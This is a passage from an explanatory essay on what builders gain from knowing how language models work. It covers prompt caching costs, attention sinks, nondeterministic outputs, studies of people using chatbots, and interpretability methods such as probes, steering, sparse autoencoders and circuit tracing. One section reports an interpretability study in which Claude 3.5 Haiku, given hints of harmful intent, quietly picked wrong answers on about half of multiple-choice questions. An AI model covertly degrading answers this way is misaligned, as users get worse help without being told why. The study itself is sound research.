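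Changing a token near the start of a prompt invalidates the cached computation for everything after it, because the computation at each later position depends on the tokens before it. Both Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide therefore recommend putting stable material first and anything that varies at the end.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day with Claude Opus 5.5. Each request contains 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and policy and 500 tokens from the customer, and gets a 300-token reply. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for writing to a five-minute cache, $0.20 for reading from the cache and $20 for output. Each read keeps the cached tokens for another five minutes at no extra charge.

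| | Fixed text | Customer's text | Reply | Per request | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.040 | $0.002 | $0.006 | $0.048 | $480 |
| Caching, fixed text first | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.006 | $0.010 | $100 |
| Caching, exact time at the top | $0.050 | $0.002 | $0.006 | $0.058 | $580 |

The second row leaves out the occasional 5-cent cache write after a quiet period. In the third, a line with the current time at the start of each prompt makes every prompt differ from its first line, so the shop keeps paying to cache text that it never reads back. An eval that scores only the answers wouldn't reveal this, since caching doesn't affect them. The builder would have to check the bill or the token counts in each response.

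More generally, suppose *N* requests share the same opening text, writing it costs *w* times the normal price and reading it costs *r* times. Processing the text then costs

*w* + (*N* − 1)*r*

instead of *N*. With *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.05, which are the rates for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ten requests cost 1.7 times the price of one. Caching is already cheaper by the second request.

Caching saves less when a model writes a lot. In an example from Anthropic's *Pricing*, an hour of coding uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Reading 40,000 of the input tokens from the cache lowers the cost only from $0.58 to about $0.43.

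Caching also complicates the advice to keep prompts short. At Opus 5.5 prices, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 2 cents. If the builder replaces it with a 10,000-token summary, the next request costs 5 cents, because the server has to write the new text to the cache. Later requests cost 0.2 cents each, so the summary becomes cheaper overall on the third request, ignoring the cost of producing it. OpenAI's recent models also require at least 1,024 tokens for caching. OpenAI calculates that over ten requests, at its usual rates, a builder would save money by expanding a 221-token prefix to 1,024 tokens.

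A builder can learn all this from documentation and save the money without examining a model's activations. Knowing about keys and values does make the rules easier to remember and apply.

### Attention sinks

Inspecting stored keys and values has also led to a useful technique. The store grows as a conversation gets longer, and an obvious way to limit it is to discard the entries for the oldest tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models failed as soon as the entries for the first few tokens were discarded.

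Xiao and colleagues found that, in most layers of the models they examined, many attention heads gave a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They called these tokens "attention sinks". Their explanation is that a head's attention shares have to add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

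The remedy was to keep the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a long book, Llama 2 13B's perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.4 with the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.6, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. The method kept models stable over millions of tokens, but the models still had no access to the discarded text.

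Some newer models have a remedy built in. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from 2025, add a learned number *b* to each head's softmax:

*A*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*b*) + Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)]

Here *s*ⱼ is the score for position *j*. The extra term lets the shares add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, instead uses a gate that can reduce a head's output. The companies behind closed models mostly don't publish such details.

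Inspecting the model's internals mattered here because the obvious fix failed and the output gave little clue why. This helped the people who write serving software and design models. A customer who rents a model doesn't have to decide anything about attention sinks, and even a company running its own model can usually let the software handle them.

### Why the same request gets different answers

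One reason is sampling, and builders can control how random it is with a setting called temperature, *T*, on models that offer it. The software divides the logits by *T* before applying softmax. In the earlier example, "Austin" has a probability of 84% at *T* = 1 and 98% at *T* = 0.5. By convention, *T* = 0 means always taking the most probable token. The same prompt should then always get the same answer, and Uzan and Pinter used this setting to make their test deterministic.

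The answers can still vary. The blogger zhu-weijie (2025) reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different outputs. The outputs varied because computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

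Willison quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server changes. Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 outputs were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how this was added as an option to SGLang, a program for running models.

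People noticed the symptom in the model's behaviour and found the cause by studying the software that does the arithmetic, without interpreting any weights or activations. The explanation is close to the GPU details that Ng thought users could ignore, but it affects a builder's decisions. A test that requires the assistant to repeat an earlier answer word for word may fail even if nobody has changed anything. Customers of a closed model should therefore check the substance of the answer and run each case several times. A company that runs its own model can turn on the deterministic option if it needs to reproduce an incident exactly.

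Current models give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers to each of four versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

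If every attempt had a 97% chance of success and errors were independent, the share of questions answered correctly all 16 times would have fallen to 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%. The actual share was higher, so the errors are concentrated in certain questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had failed, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

### Do these facts expire?

Advice based on models' weaknesses goes out of date as models improve. Ng's main example, asking a model to think step by step, illustrates this. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the advice in *Prompting Science Report 2*, part of a series from the Wharton business school. Models that don't reason by default improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20–80% longer.

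The mechanism Ng described still applies, because models still write one token at a time. But developers have trained reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, so the builder no longer has to ask them to. The advice can become useful again when a builder turns reasoning down to save money, as o4-mini's results on its low-effort setting suggest. A builder who knows why the advice worked is more likely to notice this than one who only memorised the phrase.

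Other popular advice never had such a clear mechanism behind it. AI companies have often encouraged users to give the model a role, such as a tax expert. The fourth Wharton report tested expert roles on six models with graduate-level questions and found no consistent improvement in accuracy, and some answers got worse, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Meincke told Penn Today that people had expected roles to help when LLMs first came out, but that "it matters less today". All such results call for caution, because the first report in the series, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), showed that small changes to the prompt or the scoring can produce very different results from the same model.

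Knowing about prompt caching has become more valuable. When OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o, reading from the cache cost half the normal price, and on its latest models it costs a twentieth. But the detailed rules change quickly. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes sending GPT-5.6 two requests with the same 40,000-token opening and different questions. The second request read nothing from the cache, although older models reused shared openings in similar tests.

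According to OpenAI's guide, the difference arises because older models saved the prompt at regular intervals, while GPT-5.6 by default saves it at the end of the latest message, which in this case included the question. The builder can fix this by marking where the shared text ends. The rules changed again with GPT-6.2, which places the separate "instructions" field after the conversation, so a builder who keeps permanent instructions in that field pays full price for them on every request.

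## Do people who know more about models get better results from them?

Some people are clearly better than others at working with a chatbot, but there is little sign so far that technical knowledge is the reason. If Ng is right that such knowledge leads to better choices, people who know more about models should get better results. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on ordinary users, mostly with exam questions and puzzles, but few of the studies measured technical knowledge well.

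### Working alone and working with a chatbot

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate skill at using a chatbot from skill at the task. Their data come from *ChatBench*, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman built by turning exam questions into conversations. Working alone, the 667 participants first answered three multiple-choice questions in maths, physics or moral reasoning. They then answered nine more with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, chosen at random.

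People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. So Llama helped people even though it scored lower than they did alone. In 2025, Riedl and Weidmann had estimated gains of 29 and 23 points from the same 667 people, so the exact figures depend on the analysis.

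To compare the two skills, they used item response theory, a method that exam designers also use. It estimates an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question, and assumes that

*P*(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))]

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the chatbot, and let each question's difficulty differ between the two settings. In their model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Ability with the chatbot covers everything from wording the request to deciding whether to believe the reply.

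Three questions give very little information about one person's solo ability, so the method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the group as a whole. A model with two abilities per person predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one.

The correlation between people's ability to answer questions alone and their ability to answer them with the chatbot was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Solo ability therefore predicted about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in ability with the chatbot. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, or about 41% of the variation. The overlap between the two skills is therefore probably larger than 12%, but answering well with a chatbot still takes more than being good at the questions.

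### Taking the model's perspective

Riedl and Weidmann think another part is theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. They had an LLM score each participant's messages on how far they took account of the information the chatbot had. Northeastern University's article about the research, *Want to get better at using AI?*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. Some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" and left out the question. Others said they weren't good at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

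People with higher scores did somewhat better with the chatbot than their solo results predicted. The correlation was 0.22, so scores explained about 5% of the variation. An LLM also rated the chatbot's replies to these people as better. Each person tended to get better replies on questions where they took more account of the chatbot than usual.

This doesn't show that taking the chatbot's perspective caused the better results. The perspective-taking scores came from the prompts, and a clear and complete prompt would probably get a good reply whatever its author was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this problem and reduced it by controlling for the length, readability and spelling of the prompts, and by measuring each person's general habit of perspective-taking from their prompts on other questions.

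The measure is also unreliable. When people scored 120 of the conversations by hand, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The evidence that perspective-taking matters more with a chatbot than without one is borderline. In the units of the formula above, its estimated effect was 0.40 for people working alone (95% interval −0.16 to 0.99). The effect was 0.65 higher with the chatbot, but the interval for that difference, 0.02 to 1.26, barely excludes zero.

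Riedl told Northeastern University that "there's no special AI skill", only ordinary soft skills. The study can't establish that, because it didn't measure what the participants knew about LLMs. Someone who leaves the question out of a prompt may be bad at imagining another point of view, or may lack the operational knowledge that the chatbot sees only the text it receives. Riedl and Weidmann argue that experience with LLMs is a stable trait, so it can't explain why one person's replies vary from question to question. But an experienced user may take more care over some questions than others.

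### People who say they know more

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated their own scores and rated their AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire.

| | Average out of 20 |
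|---|---|
| People without AI (an earlier sample of 3,543) | 9.5 |
| People with GPT-4o | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 13.7 |
| What the people with GPT-4o thought they had scored | 16.5 |

GPT-4o helped, but on average the participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

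Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI did not score higher. The correlation between reported understanding and score was −0.06 (95% interval about −0.18 to 0.07), which rules out a large benefit on this task. These participants also overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so a person one standard deviation above average in reported understanding overestimated by about 0.8 questions more than the average participant. A second study of 452 people, which paid participants for judging their own performance accurately, found the same general pattern.

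These results don't establish that technical knowledge makes people overconfident, because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who overrates their knowledge may well overrate their score too. Real knowledge also had little chance to help, since the researchers provided a button that copied each problem for pasting into the chat.

People also misjudge how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, which included adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort on these tasks.

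Paying people for correct answers helps only a little when the AI is bad. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly. People with access to the model answered 9% correctly, or 16% when they were rewarded for correct answers.

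### Teaching people how models work

Training studies are better evidence than questionnaires because the researchers control what people learn. Researchers cite *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) as evidence that non-experts often struggle to write reliable prompts without structured help.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop explained how LLMs generate text and why they make mistakes. Students then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not attended it worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot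 needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. When students without the training tried to improve a complete prompt by replacing it with their own, they usually got lower marks than when they accepted it. The workshop students didn't get lower marks when they replaced a prompt.

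The evidence for better final scores is weaker than the evidence for better habits. A rank-based test gave a *p*-value of 0.04, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups' average scores includes zero, running from about −0.2 to 2.4 points. The school timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. The students' ratings of their own attitudes and knowledge about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01), another reason to be cautious about the questionnaire Fernandes and colleagues used.

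*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised experiment with 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. Nineteen read a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, and described its main weaknesses and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with solutions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

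The students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 27 points lower to 13 points higher). They also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the other group, and that difference is less likely to be chance (*p* = 0.025). They said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works, so the text seems to have taught them something, but it may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

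Other research also suggests that suspicion alone isn't enough. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying shapes and made it worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the research centre where they work, urging participants to be sceptical tended to lower their performance. But Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. One text was simply a warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data.

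The French workshop may have worked better because it was longer and the students practised. Neither experiment can show whether the explanation of how LLMs work made any difference, because both combined it with practical advice. The French students might have done just as well if they had spent the whole two hours checking prompts and replies.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work. It also suggests giving them reports on how a model is likely to behave, since most people can't tell what a benchmark score of 85% means for them. For a user deciding whether to trust an answer, knowing how the model behaves seems more directly useful than an explanation of next-token prediction, and an experiment could compare the two.

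### Do explanations help?

An AI system can also explain its individual answers. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which AI advice came with explanations but people couldn't ask questions about it. The 1,621 participants judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems, either alone or with the advice. Participants with the advice gained almost entirely by accepting it when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than participants working alone.

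People achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement that was possible if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves. The reanalysis doesn't compare advice with and without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations helped at all. But the explanations didn't enable people to catch the AI's mistakes reliably.

Comparisons of different kinds of help support the same conclusion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while sources helped them accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. This makes sense because readers can check a source, while a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone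 don't reduce over-reliance.

An accurate account of a model's internal computation might still be useful despite these results. The explanations in these studies were meant to help people judge individual answers, but an engineer might use an account of the computation to find out why a whole class of requests fails.

Few engineers outside the interpretability field try its methods. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say the tools require specialised software and a deep understanding of model internals. Citing Ashtari and colleagues (2023), they say people outside the field often lack this expertise and so rarely adopt the methods, especially when something simpler is available. Most of the methods also need white-box access, which customers of closed models don't have.

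Even someone with the right expertise and access may not get a usable answer. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that layers 7 and 9 interact but still doesn't know what to fix. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and a list of the pixels that mattered doesn't show this. Many studies also examine how a model chooses a single token, although real applications generate many.

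Orgad and colleagues are mostly interpretability researchers, and they want their field to produce more practical results. On their account, low adoption is poor evidence about whether knowledge of internals is valuable. Practitioners may be ignoring something useful because it is too hard to obtain, or they may have correctly judged that it isn't worth the effort.

### What the studies leave untested

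None of these studies taught people mechanistic knowledge and then measured how well they worked with models. Puppart and Aru's text came closest, but it explained next-token prediction, which is operational knowledge. The participants were also users answering set questions, while Ng's claim was about developers, who make many decisions over weeks and can test the results.

A direct test would randomly assign builders to two groups. One group would learn how a model produces a certain kind of error, such as failing to follow a rule in a long document. The other would spend the same amount of time reading examples of the error. Both groups would then build the same application, and the researchers would score the results on cases that neither group had seen. Without the second group, the researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from understanding how the model produces the error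 or just from paying more attention to it.

The experiment would have to be much larger than Puppart and Aru's. Final scores in the French study differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, researchers would need roughly 16/0.3² ≈ 180 people in each group, ten times as many as took part in Estonia.

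## What do researchers learn by looking inside, and how do they check it?

Researchers have to work out how a model produces an error before anyone can teach it to builders. They can read the model's activations, which shows what information is there, or change them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a detailed causal understanding. To get one, researchers usually have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output.

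### Reading a property from the activations

The simplest way to read activations is with a linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry the fact that a request is harmful. They run the model on a few thousand requests that people have labelled, save the vector *h* from one layer and one token position each time, and train the probe to predict the label:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

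probability = 1 / [1 + exp(−score)]

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* and leaves the model alone. Take a vector with three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with *w* = (1, 0, 2) and *b* = −1. The score is

1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 2

and the probability is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.88. In Llama 3.1 8B the sum would have 4,096 terms.

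Researchers test a probe on new examples, preferably of a different kind, in case it has learned an accidental clue such as length. They can also train an identical probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the second probe fits its training examples just as well, the first may only have memorised the examples it was trained on.

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose a later neuron has input weights *u* = (0, 1, 0), so it reads only the second number in *h*, which the probe gives no weight. If every other later component also read only that number, the probe would still detect harmfulness, but harmfulness would have no effect on the answer. Datta and colleagues' counting study found a fairly similar case, in which the activations carried the right count but the last layers counteracted it.

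### Changing the activations

Steering adds a vector *v* to the activations while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how strongly *v* is added, and a negative α reverses its direction. A common choice for *v* is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If adding *v* makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction can influence refusal.

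In the small example, steering with *v* = *w* and α = −0.8 changes *h* to (1.2, −1, −1.1). The probe's score falls from 2 to −2, and its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. This drop follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about the model. The neuron that uses only the second number still receives −1. Researchers have to judge steering by what the model then writes.

In general, steering changes the input of a later neuron by α(*u* · *v*), which is close to zero when the neuron doesn't read from that direction. Goel, Kauvar and Turner support this in a May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early research findings. They report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour.

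A large α can push activations far outside their normal range, where almost any direction may disrupt the output. So researchers also steer with random vectors of the same length for comparison. Even a successful result shows only that a direction can change the behaviour, not that the model ordinarily uses it.

Activation patching partly avoids this problem because it uses activations that the model itself has produced. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. Suppose they measure how far the logit for "Sacramento" exceeds the logit for "Austin". The difference is −4 on the Dallas prompt and 5 on a matching prompt about Oakland. After they copy one vector from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, it is 2. The patch has produced

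[2 − (−4)] / [5 − (−4)] ≈ 67%

of the full change. Repeating this for ten tokens and 32 layers takes 320 runs and gives a map of where the relevant information travels.

Researchers can also remove an activation to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Copying an activation in can show only that it is enough to change the answer. The two tests can give different results when a model has more than one way to reach the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had on the Dallas prompt.

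### Finding features and circuits

Probes and steering vectors need a property that somebody has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties without a list. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features, usually chosen from tens of thousands or more:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of *f* can be exactly zero. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature, and researchers can steer with it. Training reduces

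‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the other penalises too much feature activity. The researcher chooses λ. For example, a short description of an activation might have an error of 0.5 and total feature activity of 3, while a fuller one has an error of 0.1 and activity of 6. The fuller description has the lower total at λ = 0.1 (0.7 against 0.8), but the shorter one does at λ = 0.2 (1.1 against 1.3). The features the SAE finds in the same activations can therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

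Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. The name is a guess, which they can test on other passages or by steering. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences instead.

Researchers can check how much an SAE has missed by replacing the real activations with *ĥ* and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought people outside the field missed this because papers reported the rise in loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss is much harder to reduce when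 it is already low. Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The test is still good, although Bushnaq's estimate is two years old.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how features combine to produce one answer. Lindsey and colleagues used it on the Dallas prompt, and also to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyming words before it writes a line of verse.

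1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, which produces approximately the same outputs from a few active features.
2. They run a prompt and hold the attention shares fixed at the values from that run.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the strength of the connection, so a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature.
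4. They discard the small contributions and group similar features, which leaves a diagram that people can read.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step matters because the diagram describes the replacement model rather than the original. The diagram shows whatever the features fail to reproduce as unexplained error. Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism they already understand, as Goodfire did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Arora and colleagues avoided using a replacement model by tracing circuits through the original model's own neurons. They found that an explanation takes about as few neurons as it would SAE features.

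The basic method holds attention fixed, so it can show what an attention head copied but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. In some cases, the reason it attended there is the main thing to explain.

### Why Claude picked the wrong answer

For a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and three colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got every one right. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers call this effect "harm pressure". They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

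With two choices, 48.1% is close to chance. A model that always withheld the right answer would score 0%. So the score isn't clear evidence of a policy of misleading the user, although the model might have had one on some questions.

The researchers tested whether the harmful context changed which answer the model represented as correct. They used a feature that is active on correct answers in ordinary multiple-choice questions. Under harm pressure the feature was less active overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the information about which answer was correct was nearly always present. The researchers left the other 7% for later work.

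Something was interfering with the model's attention. In ordinary questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct answer and copy its letter forward, but here they often attended to the wrong one. If the model had selected the right answer as usual and a later layer had reversed the choice, those heads would still have attended mostly to the correct answer.

The explanation that survived involves refusal. An attention score compares a query from the position that is collecting information with a key from the position that might supply it. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, with activations *f*ₐ and directions *v*ₐ at the collecting position and *g*ᵦ and *u*ᵦ at the other, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

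*s* = Σₐ Σᵦ *f*ₐ *g*ᵦ (*W*_Q *v*ₐ) · (*W*_K *u*ᵦ)

The matrices *W*_Q and *W*_K produce queries and keys, and the formula leaves out a constant scaling factor. Each pair of features raises or lowers the score. The heads normally find the right letter because pairing a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer with the "correct answer" feature raises the score strongly.

Under harm pressure, a competing pair becomes active. The query-side feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else. The key-side features detect harmful phrases. The researchers compared this pair with 1,000 random pairs of features at one of the heads, and its effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. When they paired "refuse and redirect" with "correct answer", the effect was negligible.

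So the refusal feature lowers attention to text that looks harmful, whether or not it is correct. When the right answer would help someone do harm, it presumably often looks more harmful than the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer normally scores 3 and the wrong one 1. If harm detection subtracts 2.5 from the right answer and 0.2 from the wrong one, the scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the head copies the wrong letter. This mechanism involves no reasoning about whether to deceive the user.

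The researchers tested the explanation by steering.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection strengthened on the wrong answer | 81% |
| Harmful statement, base model | 100% |

Suppressing that single feature undid nearly all the damage. Steering only the query side of some attention heads in the middle layers had the same effect, and the heads' attention moved back towards the right answers. This is much better evidence than the feature's presence alone. However, the researchers measured the recovery on the same 129 questions that led them to the feature. New questions would test it better, as would steering other refusal features by the same amount.

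The experiments that targeted harm detection gave more mixed results. Making the wrong answer look harmful restored accuracy to 81%, but weakening harm detection on the right answer didn't work consistently. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over more layers or features. They also found that parts of the activations their features didn't capture interact with "refuse and redirect".

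The base model, meaning the model before its training as an assistant, was unaffected, so that training must have brought out the behaviour. The study can't show whether the training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. The researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice.

A builder could have found the drop in accuracy with an eval and reversed it by deleting the harmful statement. But all three explanations predict wrong letters in the output, so researchers had to measure attention and features to choose between them.

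### Superposition

Goel and colleagues' explanation depends on features that another network extracted from Claude's activations. Researchers began using such networks because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

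The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated ones together. Two numbers are enough to show how this could work for three features. Give the features the directions

*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, the vector is (1, 0). Multiplying it by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the same procedure gives about 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0. The packing works well as long as the features are rarely active together. In 4,096 dimensions there is room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular, so the interference between any two can be much smaller.

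Each of the two numbers in this example depends on several features, so neither has a simple meaning. If real networks work like this, inspecting neurons one at a time will be misleading, so researchers first need something like an SAE to separate the features.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, a network represents two features with two neurons, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has no more features than neurons. Features might also be nonlinear, or the network might combine parts without using separate features at all.

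*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) studied AlexNet, an early image model. It found that principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most, were easier to interpret than single neurons and gave a more complete account of the network.

### The case for single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence, some of which he had helped create. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there to recover it later. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. He also says that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape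 they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its design and on weak tools for inspecting it. He changed the design without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that respond to unrelated things.

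For language models, he audited Qwen3-32B. In models of this type a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input *x*:

activation = SiLU(*w*_g · *x*) × (*w*_u · *x*)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

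Part of the difference comes from how Cammarata decides that two jobs are related. He followed neurons through training and saw them grow by a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call those inputs unrelated.

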